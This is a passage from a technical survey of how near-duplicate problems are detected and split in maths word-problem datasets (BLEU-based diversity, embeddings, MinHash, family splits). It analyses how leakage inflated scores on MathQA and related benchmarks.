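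Koncel-Kedziorski and colleagues use both measures to choose varied subsets and report how this affected solvers' accuracy. Their program starts with one random problem and repeatedly adds the problem that overlaps least with those already chosen. Choosing half of each collection this way lowered lexical overlap by 17% to 23%. Template overlap fell by 97% in SimulEq-L but by only 2.8% in SingleOp, because SingleOp's problems each use a single operation and so have only a few possible templates.

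### Lexicon diversity

*A Diverse Corpus for Evaluating and Developing English Math Word Problem Solvers* (Miao, Liang and Su, 2020) introduced ASDiv, a set of 2,305 elementary-school problems, and a similarity measure that avoids two weaknesses of lexical overlap. The measure replaces names and numbers with placeholders, so problems that differ only in those details match exactly. It also compares each problem with the one most similar to it instead of averaging over all pairs.

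The measure uses BLEU, a score that researchers developed to compare machine translations with human ones. To compare problem P with problem Q, BLEU takes the share of P's single words that also occur in Q, then does the same for sequences of two, three and four words. If these shares are p₁, p₂, p₃ and p₄:

BLEU(P, Q) = b × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

The factor b is 1 unless P is shorter than Q, in which case it lowers the score. Without it, a two-word text could get high shares just by containing very little. Because BLEU(P, Q) and BLEU(Q, P) can differ, Miao and colleagues average the two. The lexicon diversity of a problem is:

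LD = 1 − the highest two-way average BLEU with any other problem

A problem scores 0 if the collection has another problem that is identical to it apart from names and numbers. The diversity of a collection is the average of its problems' scores, so the 1,000 problems in the example of identical twins would have a diversity of 0.

With placeholders for the numbers, the replica of the pipe problem is identical to the original, so its diversity is 0. The look-alike shares 21 of 22 words, 19 of 21 two-word sequences, 17 of 20 three-word sequences and 16 of 19 four-word sequences. This gives a BLEU of 0.89 and a diversity of 0.11. The paraphrase shares no three-word sequence with the original, so its BLEU is 0 and its diversity is 1, the same as for a problem on a completely different subject. Miao and colleagues also reduce words to their dictionary form and drop very common ones, which would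 change the look-alike's score somewhat.

To check a split, Miao and colleagues compare each test problem only with the training problems. They also measure diversity within the test set, because they point out that the first check is not enough by itself. Someone could take one unusual problem out of the training data and copy it 300 times to make a test set. Each copy would differ greatly from everything in training, but the test would in effect have a single question. Miao and colleagues used both checks in an audit of MathQA.

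They applied the same idea to grammar, replacing each word with its part of speech before computing BLEU. "Mary has 5 books" becomes a proper noun, a verb, a number and a plural noun. This can detect a problem disguised by swapping nouns. In AI2, a set of 395 arithmetic problems, 22% had an identical neighbour after masking names and numbers, and 46% had a neighbour with the same grammatical pattern. But short sentences often have the same grammar by chance, so the 46% figure is weaker evidence of copying.

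### SVAMP and the limits of diversity

Miao and colleagues argue that a collection with low diversity exaggerates solvers' ability, and they found higher accuracy on a less diverse set than on their own. Patel and colleagues object that lexical diversity is not a reliable guide to the quality of a test. Their evidence is SVAMP, a set of 1,000 arithmetic problems they wrote by varying 100 seed problems from ASDiv-A, the arithmetic part of ASDiv.

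Many of SVAMP's variations change only a few words of the seed problem but require a different equation. One seed problem is to find how many balloons Allan and Jake have together, and a variation is to find how many more Jake has than Allan. As a result, SVAMP's lexicon diversity is only 0.22, compared with 0.50 for ASDiv-A. The best model's accuracy was still lower on SVAMP (43.8%) than on ASDiv-A (82.2%), so low diversity does not necessarily make a test easy.

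The two accuracy figures are not fully comparable, because the model had trained on other problems from the same set for the ASDiv-A test, but on MAWPS and ASDiv-A for the SVAMP test. When Patel and colleagues added SVAMP problems based on other seeds to the training data, the best accuracy on SVAMP rose to about 65%, still well below the 82.2% on ASDiv-A, even though SVAMP is much less diverse.

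Their earlier example of Jack's and Mary's pens, in which changing one name changes the solution, shows why the measure can mislead. Miao and colleagues treat problems that differ only in names or numbers as identical, so this pair has a diversity of 0. Replacing names with placeholders helps reveal replicas, but here it removes the one word that makes the solutions different.

High diversity does not guarantee a sound test either. ASDiv-A has a diversity score of 0.50, yet the best model could solve most of its problems with the questions removed. Low diversity is still useful for choosing which problems to inspect, since most replicas will score low. But the score for a whole collection doesn't show whether models can pass the test by recall or other shortcuts.

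### Embeddings

All the measures based on wording fail on the paraphrase because it uses different words. Embeddings are an attempt to compare meanings instead. An embedding model is a neural network that turns a text into a list of numbers, often hundreds or thousands of them. Its developers train it to give similar lists to texts with similar meanings. A program can then treat each list as an arrow in a space with many dimensions and measure how closely two arrows point in the same direction:

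cosine similarity = (u · v) ÷ (length of u × length of v)

Here u · v means multiplying the matching numbers in the two lists and adding the results. For the lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), this is 12 + 12 = 24. Both arrows have length 5, so the similarity is 24/(5 × 5) = 0.96. Arrows that point the same way score 1, and arrows at right angles score 0.

*SABER-MATH* (Georgiev, Drencheva and colleagues, 2026) tested how well such models find rewritten problems. A language model rewrote 1,000 problems, mostly from secondary school and competitions, keeping the mathematical content but renaming variables, changing the story and altering the notation where possible. The researchers then placed each new version among about 71,000 other problems, and each system ranked them all by similarity to the original.

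| System | How it compares problems | Rewritten version ranked first | In the top 64 | Median rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReasonEmbed-Qwen3-8B | Embeddings, with training on reasoning data | 45.4% | 95.1% | 2 |
| Gemini-001 | General-purpose embeddings | 34.1% | 87.7% | 3 |
| Text-Embedding-3-Large | General-purpose embeddings | 9.0% | 43.1% | 116 |
| BM25 | Shared words, with more weight on rare ones | 8.4% | 32.1% | 436 |
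| Jaccard | Shared words ÷ all words in either problem | 4.6% | 17.9% | 5,505 |

ReasonEmbed ranked the right problem first more often than any of the other 34 systems in this test, and about ten times as often as Jaccard, a measure similar to MAWPS's lexical overlap. It still ranked some other problem first more than half the time. Using only the nearest neighbour would therefore miss many rewritten copies, while using the top 64 would include nearly all of them but leave many unrelated problems to sort through.

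The choice of embedding model made a large difference. OpenAI's Text-Embedding-3-Large was barely better than BM25 at ranking the right problem first, and several other embedding models were worse than BM25. Georgiev and colleagues attribute BM25's advantage over those models to rare mathematical notation that survived the rewriting.

In a second version of the test, each system searched only 150 problems, which made it practical to include rerankers. These read two problems together instead of comparing separate embeddings. The best reranker ranked the rewritten version first 91.3% of the time, compared with 67.5% for the best embedding model and 61.8% for Approach Zero, an older system that compares the structure of formulas. Like template overlap, Approach Zero does better when the rewrite changes the words but not the mathematics. Rerankers are too slow to run on every pair in a large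 collection, but they could check a short list produced by an embedding model.

These rewrites were deliberately thorough, and many crowdworkers' paraphrases are probably easier to find. But the test measured only how well systems find true matches, not how often they give high scores to look-alikes. A single word such as "empties" may have little effect on the embedding of a whole problem.

### Scores for the three variants

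The table below compares each variant of the pipe problem with the original. Edit distance and LCS are in words. Lexicon diversity is for the pair alone, with the numbers in the text replaced by placeholders and nothing else changed. The cosine similarities are illustrative and do not come from a real model. The other scores follow from the formulas above.

| Measure | Score for a close match | Replica | Paraphrase | Look-alike |
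|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit distance | Low | 2 | 22 | 1 |
| Normalised edit distance | Near 0 | 0.09 | 0.81 | 0.05 |
| LCS similarity | Near 100 | 91 | 33 | 95 |
| Lexical overlap | Near 1 | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.88 |
| Template overlap | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Lexicon diversity | Near 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.11 |
| Cosine similarity (illustrative) | Near 1 | 0.97 | 0.88 | 0.96 |

An ideal measure would match the original with the replica and the paraphrase but not with the look-alike. Only template overlap does this here, and it would also match the original with the problem about Ana and Ben painting a fence. This is useful for grouping problems into families, but a search for copied text would also need a measure based on wording.

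## Filtering by nearest neighbour and splitting by family

AQuA's makers deleted replicas of their held-out problems from the training data, which protected that test set. Other projects delete near-duplicates from the whole collection, or keep them all and put each family of near-duplicates entirely in either the training set or the test set.

### AQuA's held-out filter

*Program Induction by Rationale Generation* describes a procedure with four steps:

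1. Take 500 of the 104,519 problems out of the collection, 250 for development and 250 for testing.
2. For each of the 500, list the closest training problems by character edit distance.
3. Have a person go through the lists and mark the replicas.
4. Delete the marked problems from the training data.

Removing the held-out problems left 104,019. The final training set has 100,949, so the makers deleted another 3,070, an average of about six for every held-out problem. Workers could choose which seed to copy, so some held-out problems may have had dozens of replicas and others none.

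The paper gives neither the length of the lists nor the criterion for a replica. The lists must have averaged at least six entries, because the makers deleted that many problems per list. If every list had ten entries, a held-out problem with 30 replicas would still have had 20 in the training data. It would be safer to keep reading down each list until several problems in a row are clearly unrelated. The criterion matters too, because a strict reader might delete problems in which only the numbers had changed but keep one that also had new names and a reworded question. A full paraphrase would probably be too far down the list for anyone to see.

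The search compared held-out problems only with training problems, so families within the training set remained there. They give popular seeds extra weight in training but don't leak answers to the official test. Anyone who draws a new test set from AQuA's training data, however, has to repeat the search. The held-out set could also contain near-duplicate pairs, about seven if the makers chose it at random and each problem had about six relatives in the collection.

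Searching for copies of 500 problems takes 500 × 104,019 comparisons, or about 52 million. Comparing every problem in the collection with every other takes 104,519 × 104,518 ÷ 2, or about 5.5 billion, which is 105 times as many.

### Three orders of work

A project can delete near-duplicates before the split, delete them after it, or group them into families and split by family. Suppose a collection has 1,000 problems, of which 400 have no near-duplicates and 600 form 60 families of ten. The makers want to hold out a tenth for testing. The table shows the expected results, counting each of the 400 as a family of one.

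| Order of work | Training problems | Test problems | Problems lost | Different families in the test | Test problems from families of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete near-duplicates, then split | 414 | 46 | 540 | 46 | 13% |
| Hold out, then delete from training | 568 | 100 | 332 | 79 | 60% |
| Hold out, then delete from the test | 900 | 40 | 60 | 40 | 0% |
| Split by family | 900 | 100 | 0 | 46 | 60% |

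Deleting near-duplicates before splitting loses the most data, from both the training and test sets. In *GraphPart*, Teufel, Gíslason and colleagues (2023) call this the accepted method for biological sequences, where related proteins cause the same problem as replicas, but they object that it discards the information in the differences between related items. Deletion also changes what the test measures. The large families make up 60% of the original collection but only 13% of the test, so unusual problems count for much more.

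Whether that change is an improvement depends on how people will use the model. Allamanis (2018) argues in *The Adverse Effects of Code Duplication in Machine Learning Models of Code* that duplicates belong in a test only if they will also occur in real use. Programmers copy and paste a repeated file instead of retyping it, so a tool that suggests the next word of code should not get credit for predicting one. A tool that recovers the original names in scrambled code may well be used on the same libraries many times, in which case its test should include the duplicates.

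Holding out the test problems first and then deleting from training, as in AQuA, leaves the test set unchanged but removes every family with a member in the test from the training data. In the example this removes 37% of the training problems, compared with 3% in AQuA, where the test set was less than 0.5% of the collection. The method therefore suits a small test set. It can also remove all the training problems of common kinds, so the score may understate how well a model would do on those kinds after training on all the data.

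*PhreshPhish* (2025), a collection of web pages for training phishing detectors, deletes near-duplicates from the test set instead. Many phishing sites are built from the same ready-made kit, but its creators usually could not tell which kit a site came from, so they dropped every test page that was too similar to a training page. This keeps all the training data, but in the word-problem example it would leave only the 40 test problems that are unlike any other. A family of ten would survive only if the random draw put all ten in the test set.

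Splitting by family loses nothing and keeps the mix of problems, but 60 of the 100 test problems then come from just six families. Suppose that a model has a true accuracy of 50% and solves either every problem in a family or none. Its score would typically be off by about 13 points, compared with 5 points for 100 unrelated problems. Allamanis suggests giving each family the same total weight:

weighted accuracy = sum of (1 ÷ size of the problem's family in the test) over correct answers ÷ number of families in the test

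This reduces the typical error in the example to about 7 points. It also gives unusual problems more weight, as deleting the near-duplicates would.

### Finding the families

The easiest way to find families is to record them during collection. Recording which seed each AQuA worker chose would have linked every replica to its seed without any text comparison.

*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) shows how easily a split can put related problems on both sides, even when their origin is known. It uses GSM-Symbolic, a set of templates that generate new versions of 100 GSM8K questions at three levels of difficulty. The researchers first split the templates separately within each level, so versions of one question could end up in both sets. They then repeated the analysis with a split by original question. Their main result did not change. A second result, for models given 16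 attempts at each problem, looked weaker, partly because the new split left fewer distinct questions in one of the sets.

Records miss some duplicates, because two seeds from different websites may be the same problem, and a problem that a worker copied from the web has no seed. In *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026), the training data and the benchmark had no problem identifiers in common, but 298 of the 950 benchmark rows (31.4%) had exactly the same problem statement as a training row. The project had reissued 34 statements under new identifiers. Allamanis found a similar limit in Java-Large, a collection of program files. With a random split, 24.1% of test files had a near-duplicate in training. Keeping each software project on one side of the split reduced this to 8.9%. Some duplicates remained because programmers also copy files between projects.

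The remaining links have to come from comparing texts. *Corporate-Family Resolution Is Not a String-Matching Problem* (2026) describes a procedure for combining links of different kinds, used on a collection of parent companies and their subsidiaries. The procedure merges any two families that share a company or a name, and repeats this until no links between families remain. It then takes the merged families from largest to smallest and puts each in whichever set is furthest below its target size. Starting with the largest makes the targets easier to reach, because the small families can fill the gaps. The result was almost exactly the planned split of 60% for training and 20% for each of the other two sets. A final program checks for links between the sets and stops the build if it finds any.

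The order in which groups are assigned to splits can bias the test set. *Standing on Open Shoulders* (2026) fills the validation and test sets with the smallest groups first and leaves the largest for training, using photographs from wildlife cameras. This meets the targets closely, but with word problems it would fill the test set with unusual problems and leave out the most-copied seeds.

### Chaining

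Merging linked families can join problems that have little in common. Suppose that a program links any two problems within two word edits of each other, and the collection contains these three:

- **A:** Ann has 5 more pens than Tom, who has 8. How many pens has Ann?
- **B:** Ann has 5 fewer pens than Tom, who has 8. How many pens has Ann?
- **C:** Ann has 5 fewer pens than Tom, who has 8. How many pens have they?

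Problems A, B and C have the answers 13, 3 and 11. A and B are one edit apart, and B and C are two apart. A and C are three apart, which is over the limit, but they join the same family because both resemble B. Through this effect, called chaining, a fourth problem that resembles C could bring in others that look nothing like A.

In large collections, chaining can make a family split impossible. *Does a Self-Learning Migration Agent Learn?* (2026) uses 1,833 paired items for moving software from one database system to another. When the researchers grouped pairs that shared either a target feature or a section of documentation, 1,754 of them (96%) fell into one family. They then grouped by target feature alone, which gave 664 families, the largest with 51 pairs. The share of test pairs with a target feature that also appeared in the training data fell from 72% to zero, but many test pairs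 still shared a section of documentation with the training data.

Chaining also depends on how loosely a program defines a link. *Scoring, Not Learning* (2026) groups photographs of cheeses by comparing short digital fingerprints. The largest group had 131 images when fingerprints could differ by two bits, the same as for exact copies, and 617 when they could differ by six.

One way to limit chaining is to build each group around a central item. In *E-Waste-Bench* (2026), a collection of images of computer hardware, every image in a group has a fingerprint within 6 of 64 bits of the central image's fingerprint. With the pen problems, B would join A's group, and C would start a new one because it is too far from A. But B and C still count as near-duplicates, and a split could now put one in training and the other in test. *E-Waste-Bench* reports a leakage rate of 0, against 0.75 for a random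 split, but its measure counts only images from the same group and would miss a pair like B and C.

Teufel and colleagues warn against splitting by such groups for this reason, and found in tests on proteins that it left similar sequences in both the training and test sets. *Refnd* (2026) reports the same problem with short protein fragments. When the fragments were split by groups from a standard clustering program, a substantial share of test fragments were more similar to a training fragment than the limit allowed.

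Teufel and colleagues' program, GraphPart, combines family splitting with a little deletion. It compares all pairs and merges linked groups, but skips any merger that would make a group larger than one part of the planned split. It then assigns the groups to parts, and moves or deletes individual items until no linked pair is divided between parts. If A were in training and C in the test, deleting B would be enough. On RNA sequences, GraphPart kept more than 95% of the data, while deleting all near-duplicates before splitting removed most of it. But when the definition of a link was very loose, GraphPart deleted so much that whole parts of the split disappeared.

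Chaining matters less when a project deletes near-duplicates, but the order of deletion affects how many problems remain. If B is linked to both A and C, which aren't linked to each other, keeping B means deleting A and C, while deleting the problem with the most links first removes only B.

### MinHash

Comparing all pairs is impractical for large collections, since 11 million problems make about 60 trillion pairs. MinHash finds pairs that are likely to be similar without comparing every pair. *SomaliWeb v1* (2026), a collection of Somali web pages, gives a worked example of this method.

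A program lists every three-word sequence in each text. The similarity *s* of two texts is the number of sequences in both lists divided by the number in at least one. The program then applies a hash function, which turns each sequence into a random-looking number that is the same wherever the sequence appears. It keeps only the smallest number for each text.

The chance that two texts have the same smallest number is *s*, because each sequence in either text is equally likely to have the smallest number, and the texts match only if the sequence that has it is in both. One match shows little, so the program repeats this with 64 different hash functions. The share of the 64 numbers that match estimates *s*, typically to within about six percentage points when *s* is 0.5.

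To avoid comparing these lists of numbers pair by pair, the program cuts each list into 16 bands of four. It puts texts with the same four numbers in a band into the same bucket, much as a filing clerk would, and compares only texts that share a bucket. All four numbers in a given band match with probability *s*⁴, so:

chance of comparing a pair = 1 − (1 − *s*⁴)¹⁶

The chance that a pair shares a bucket is 99.98% when its similarity *s* is 0.8, 64% when *s* is 0.5 and 2.5% when *s* is 0.2. If all pairs in AQuA had a similarity of 0.07, the program would compare about 2 million of them instead of 5.5 billion. *SomaliWeb v1* then calculates the exact similarity of each pair that shares a bucket and counts the pair as duplicates if the similarity is at least 0.8.

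These settings would not work well for word problems. Changing one word in a text alters up to three of its three-word sequences, and a short problem has few of them. The pipe problem has 20, and its replica with two new numbers shares 14 of them, so *s* is 14/26, or 0.54. The program would have about a 75% chance of comparing the two, but it would reject the pair because 0.54 is below 0.8. The look-alike in which one pipe empties the tank has a similarity of 0.74, so the program would almost certainly compare it with the original, and would also reject it. The paraphrase shares no three-word sequence with the original, so the program would never find it.

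*Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) also uses MinHash to find candidate pairs, but its final check requires an edit similarity (1 minus the normalised edit distance) above 0.8. Measured over words, the replica scores 0.91, so this check would catch it. Replacing all numbers with a placeholder before hashing would work even better, because it would make the replica and the original identical. The paraphrase would still go undetected.

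### False positives and misses

Any threshold produces two kinds of error. If it is too loose, the filter links unrelated problems (false positives), and if it is too strict, the filter misses real copies. To measure both, someone has to inspect pairs on each side of the threshold.

*Dataset Collections* (2026) inspected 5,000 pairs of medical scans, including pairs the filter had not flagged. At the chosen threshold, 99% of the flagged pairs were true duplicates, but so were about a quarter of the unflagged pairs inspected. Most of these misses were only slightly beyond the threshold. Allamanis inspected 200 flagged pairs of program files and found no false positives, but checking only flagged pairs cannot reveal misses.

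The number of comparisons also affects the choice. Suppose a filter wrongly links one in every million unrelated pairs. AQuA's search for copies of held-out problems would produce about 52 false positives, each removing at most one training problem. Comparing all pairs would produce about 5,500. In a family split, each of those could join two unrelated families, and a chain of them could merge many families into one. Splitting by family therefore needs a stricter threshold than deleting copies of a small test set.

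### Filters in recent maths collections

Makers of recent maths collections often find near-duplicates by comparing embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. For *UGMathBench*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) took problems from a university's online homework system and compared them within each of 16 subjects. After inspecting pairs by hand, they set a separate similarity threshold for each subject, from 0.86 for algebra to 0.96 for set theory and logic. They then excluded any problem whose similarity to one they had already kept was above the threshold.

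Filtering reduced the *UGMathBench* collection from 14,444 problems to 5,062. Algebra fell by 87%, from 4,663 to 583. Homework systems contain many drill exercises, so much of this was probably real repetition. But short algebra questions also share stock phrases, and algebra had the loosest threshold, so the filter may have deleted some distinct problems too. The benchmark has no training set, so the deletions were meant to stop one exercise from counting many times.

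*RESEARCHMATH-14K* (Son, Yi and colleagues, 2026) collected unsolved problems from research papers and lists, where several sources often state the same problem. A single similarity threshold of 0.9 reduced the collection from 20,835 problems to 14,056. A lower threshold would have linked distinct questions from the same paper, because these often repeat the same definitions.

Some distinct problems still scored very close to the 0.9 threshold. Two questions about rotating a solid shape inside a larger one scored 0.8997. The first is whether any shape lacks a certain property, and the second is whether any shape has it apart from a few known cases. Because this pair was so close to the threshold, the filter may well have deleted a problem from some similar pairs that scored above it.

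Son and colleagues also searched for word sequences shared between their collection and the benchmarks they used for testing, and found no shared run of 14 words. To check the search, they added 71 exact copies, and it found all of them. This is good evidence against verbatim copies, but they note that the method cannot detect paraphrases or translations.

In *SAND-Math*, Manem, Brahma and colleagues (2025) used a procedure much like AQuA's, with a language model in place of the person. They used it to remove competition-style questions, which they had generated with another model, that matched a benchmark problem. For each question, they retrieved the five nearest benchmark problems by embedding and asked the judge model whether any was a duplicate. This removed four of the 16,285 questions.

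Manem and colleagues searched from each training question, so they checked every one, however many others resembled it. This avoids a weakness of AQuA's lists, which started from each held-out problem and could be too short to include all of its replicas. Manem and colleagues had to judge up to about 81,000 pairs. The same method would need about 520,000 for AQuA, which is far too many for a person to read carefully but feasible for a model.

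Manem and colleagues take the four deletions as a sign that their questions are new, which is plausible because they generated the questions without seed problems. But the judge checks only what the embedding model retrieves, and in Georgiev and colleagues' tests, embedding models often failed to rank a rewritten problem near the top. Five neighbours is a more generous limit here, because the benchmarks have only a few hundred problems in total. Planting paraphrases, as Son and colleagues did with exact copies, would show how many the method misses.

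Some projects don't use embeddings. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Closing the Data Loop*, started with 11.4 million maths questions, deleted exact duplicates and questions that shared word sequences with benchmarks, and had 4.3 million left. These checks require little enough computation to run on a collection of that size, but they would miss most paraphrases and any replicas with enough changed numbers to break up the shared sequences.

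### Why thresholds differ between embedding models

The thresholds in these projects vary widely. The table includes one from *BIG-MATH* (Albalak, Phung and colleagues, 2025), which combined several existing maths collections.

| Embedding model | Use | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| potion-base-8M | Duplicates within *SAND-Math* | 0.99 |
| text-embedding-ada-002 | Duplicates within each *UGMathBench* subject | 0.86 to 0.96 |
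| Qwen3-Embedding-8B | Duplicates within *RESEARCHMATH-14K* | 0.9 |
| gte-Qwen2-7B-instruct | Matches between *SAND-Math* and web pages | 0.85 |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | Duplicates within *BIG-MATH* | 0.5 |

Training an embedding model doesn't fix what a particular similarity score means. Suppose one model represents two unrelated problems as (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), which have a cosine similarity of 0. Another model might add the same large first number to every text, representing the problems as (10, 1, 0) and (10, 0, 1). Their similarity is now 100/101, or about 0.99, although the problems are no more alike. A threshold of 0.9 would separate them with the first model and link them with the second.

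Some of the variation comes from the researchers' aims. Albalak and colleagues tried thresholds from 0.95 down to 0.2 and found that even the strictest could group dissimilar problems, perhaps because many problems were short. They chose 0.5 because they found no remaining duplicates at that level, and accepted losing some distinct problems, which someone building a small test set might prefer to keep.

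How well an embedding model finds duplicates also depends on what it was trained to do. *Noise-Robust De-Duplication at Scale* (2022) compares methods for grouping copies of news articles, on a scale where a perfect match with the true groups scores 100 and random grouping scores about 0. A model trained to find duplicates scored 91.5, while a similar model trained to judge general similarity of meaning scored 70. Two articles on the same event can be close in meaning without either being a copy, and so can two problems about pipes and tanks. A project that changes its embedding model therefore has to set the threshold again, preferably using replicas, paraphrases and look-alikes that people have already labelled.

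## MathQA: what random re-splitting did to scores

MathQA is a set of about 37,000 multiple-choice problems from AQuA's training data. AQuA's makers had removed the training problems they found that replicated held-out ones, but families of near-duplicates remained within the training data. MathQA's makers drew a new test set at random from this data, so near-duplicates could end up in both the new training and test sets. Models trained on MathQA scored far higher on its test problems than on a version without the near-duplicates.

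### From AQuA to MathQA

Amini, Gabriel and colleagues (2019) built *MathQA* to keep AQuA's variety and remove its errors. Many AQuA rationales were wrong or left out most of the steps, so the team replaced each one with an operation program, a list of calculations that a computer can carry out. One problem is to find how long a 110-metre train travelling at 72 km/h takes to cross a 132-metre bridge. The program adds the lengths to get 242 metres, multiplies 72 by 0.2778 to convert the speed to about 20 metres a second, divides the distance by the speed to get 12.1, and rounds down to 12 seconds.

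MathQA's creators started by sorting AQuA's training problems. They counted 97,467, slightly fewer than the AQuA paper reports. They marked 17,294 (18%) as duplicates and set aside others that their programs could not handle, such as questions about number sequences. This left 65,991 solvable problems. They also noted that many AQuA problems were near-duplicates, but discussed this mainly as a cause of wrong rationales, since crowdworkers who changed a problem had not always updated its solution to match.

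Crowdworkers then built the programs by choosing operations and numbers from menus. The software accepted a program only if its result was very close to the correct answer. To cover more problems, Amini and colleagues copied finished programs to similar problems, so a whole group could share one program. They counted two problems as similar if their texts, with numbers replaced by placeholders, were within an edit distance of four words.

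This copying probably raised the share of near-duplicates in MathQA. Suppose crowdworkers wrote programs for a random 20% of the solvable problems. A problem with no near-duplicates would have a 20% chance of entering the collection. A problem in a group of ten near-duplicates would enter if workers wrote a program for any of the ten, which has a probability of 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

Copying may also have introduced errors, because a limit of four words allows matches between similar problems with different solutions. Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues (2023), in *Calc-X and Calcformers*, ran the programs and lost about 30% of the data because the result was more than 5% away from the stated answer. According to MathQA's website, every program was supposed to give the correct option. Miao and colleagues found mismatches in 27% of the arithmetic problems. They inspected 30 of the mismatches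 and judged that the program was wrong in 67% and the problem text or answer was faulty in the rest. Neither group traced the wrong programs to a cause, so copying is only one possible source.

Amini and colleagues split the collection at random into 29,837 training problems (80%), 4,475 development problems (12%) and about 3,000 test problems (8%). According to Kadlčík and colleagues, every problem in MathQA comes from AQuA's training set. AQuA's original filter therefore did nothing to keep near-duplicates of training problems out of the new test set.

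### Family size and leakage

Call the other members of a problem's family its siblings. In an 80/12/8 split, each sibling of a test problem has an 80% chance of landing in the training data and a 20% chance of landing elsewhere. If a test problem has *k* siblings:

chance that at least one sibling is in training = 1 − 0.2^*k*

| Siblings of the test problem | Chance that at least one is in training | Average number in training |
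|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 0.8 |
| 2 | 96% | 1.6 |
| 4 | 99.8% | 3.2 |
| 104 | Almost exactly 100% | 83 |

The last row is a real case from MathQA. Miao and colleagues audited the dataset with their lexicon diversity measure and found 105 problems with the same pattern, in which the solver must work out a train's length from its speed and the number of seconds it takes to cross a pole. At 100 km/h and 18 seconds, the answer is 500 metres. At 180 km/h and 7 seconds, it is 350 metres. A random split would put about 84 of the 105 problems in the training data, 13 in the development set and 8 in the test set.

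After the audit masked names and numbers, 85% of problems in the whole collection were identical to at least one other. If each of these matched exactly one other problem, then in a random split with 80% of problems in training, 68% of test problems (0.85 × 0.8) would have an identical masked problem in training. If the groups of identical problems were all large, the share would be close to 85%. The true share should lie between the two.

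MathQA's answer format makes these siblings especially useful to a model. The models that Amini and colleagues trained produce a program instead of a number, and the program refers to the numbers in the problem by their position in the text. The same program is correct for every train in the family because it multiplies the first number by 0.2778 and the result by the second number. A model can therefore copy its whole output from a training example, and the computer puts in the new numbers and does the arithmetic.

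In their audit, Miao and colleagues also compared MathQA's official test set with its training set and got an average diversity of 0.85, the highest of any collection they checked. This seems to contradict the evidence above, because it would mean few test problems had a close match in training. But if at least 68% of test problems had a diversity of 0, the average could be no higher than 0.32. The average within the test set alone was only 0.27, and a training set ten times as large, drawn at random from the same collection, should contain even closer matches.

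Either the official split was not random, or the 0.85 figure is wrong. An error in the figure seems more likely, because *Learning Math Reasoning from Self-Sampled Correct and Partially-Correct Solutions* (Ni, Inala and colleagues, 2022) reports that a later version of the data had many questions that differed only in their numbers across the training, development and test sets.

### Scores on MathQA and AQuA

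Amini and colleagues trained a neural network on MathQA and tested it on MathQA's test set and AQuA's original test set. Their best version first sorted each problem into a category, such as geometry or physics. It got 54.2% on MathQA and 37.9% on AQuA, where guessing among the five options would give 20%. The AQuA paper's earlier model scored 36.4% on AQuA.

The gap of 16.3 points is what one would expect if near-duplicates had raised the MathQA score, but the two test sets also differ in difficulty. AQuA's includes problems that the operation programs cannot handle, and on problems outside MathQA's categories the model guessed. In AQuA's development set, 25 of 254 problems (10%) were of the unsolvable kinds. If the test set is similar and the model got 20% of those right, it got 39.9% of the others right:

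0.1 × 20 + 0.9 × 39.9 ≈ 37.9

This accounts for only about 2 points of the gap. Selection probably accounts for more. MathQA contains about 37,000 of the 65,991 problems its makers considered solvable, and the ones crowdworkers managed to write programs for were probably easier than the rest. Chance matters less, since it could move the AQuA score by about 3 points either way.

AQuA's test set may also contain some near-duplicates of training problems. Kadlčík and colleagues found that about 30% of the test problems and 25% of the development problems had a lexical overlap above 0.5 with at least one training problem. The matching training problems made up about 2% of the training data, or roughly 14 for each held-out problem affected. Some were probably similar problems with different solutions. Others may be replicas that AQuA's makers missed, in which case the 37.9% score could also be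 slightly inflated.

### The GTS comparison

Miao and colleagues compared MathQA with their own, more varied collection. They used GTS, a 2019 neural network that builds an equation step by step as a tree. They took the 4,117 MathQA problems that need only basic arithmetic and no outside constants, then removed those whose program did not match the answer. The remaining 3,000 problems form MathQA-C. From their own collection, they used the 1,218 problems in ASDiv-A.

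They split each set at random into five parts, then trained GTS on four and tested it on the fifth, repeating this until every part had been the test set. GTS averaged 86% on MathQA-C and 68% on ASDiv-A. In MathQA-C, 82% of problems were identical to at least one other after masking, so between 66% and 82% of the test problems in each round should have had a match in the training data. ASDiv-A had no such matches.

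The result fits their argument that low diversity exaggerates solvers' ability, but it compares two sets of problems that differ in type and wording. MathQA-C comes from material for graduate admission tests and ASDiv-A from elementary school material. The restriction to simple arithmetic removed much of MathQA's difficulty, so the school problems may not be easier, and the gap is less striking than these sources suggest.

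GTS also had more training data from MathQA-C, about 2,400 problems compared with about 970 from ASDiv-A. UnitDep, an older statistical solver, got 78% on ASDiv-A, ten points more than GTS. Existing methods could therefore solve most of the ASDiv-A problems, and GTS may have done badly on them partly because it had too few examples. UnitDep failed to run on MathQA-C, so it can't be used to check whether the gap would hold for another solver. For these reasons, the 18-point gap is a poor estimate of inflation.

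### MathQA-Python

A better test keeps the same source of problems and removes only the near-duplicates. Austin, Odena and colleagues made this possible in *Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (2021) by translating MathQA's programs into Python to create MathQA-Python. They dropped every problem whose program did not produce the stated answer, which left 23,914 problems, with 19,209 for training, 2,822 for development and 1,883 for testing. Austin and colleagues probably kept MathQA's original split, since these proportions almost exactly match its 80/12/8.

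Austin and colleagues tested Google language models with few-shot prompting and with fine-tuning. In few-shot prompting, the model is given four solved examples and then a test problem, without any further training. In fine-tuning, the model is first trained further on the full training set. They counted a problem as solved if any of the model's many attempts was correct.

| Model size | Few-shot | Fine-tuned |
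|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | 12.5% | 74.7% |
| 68 billion | 22.3% | 79.5% |
| 137 billion | 33.4% | 81.2% |

Fine-tuning raised the largest model's score by 48 points, but by only about 10 on the paper's other benchmark, a set of short programming tasks. Austin and colleagues attribute the difference to training set size, 19,209 problems against 374. That is reasonable, but near-duplicates could also explain it, and the table gives some support for this. With four examples, the largest model solved nearly three times as many problems as the smallest. After fine-tuning, the smallest was only 6.5 points behind. Recalling a program for a familiar pattern takes much less ability than working one out, so a small model could do it nearly as well as a large one.

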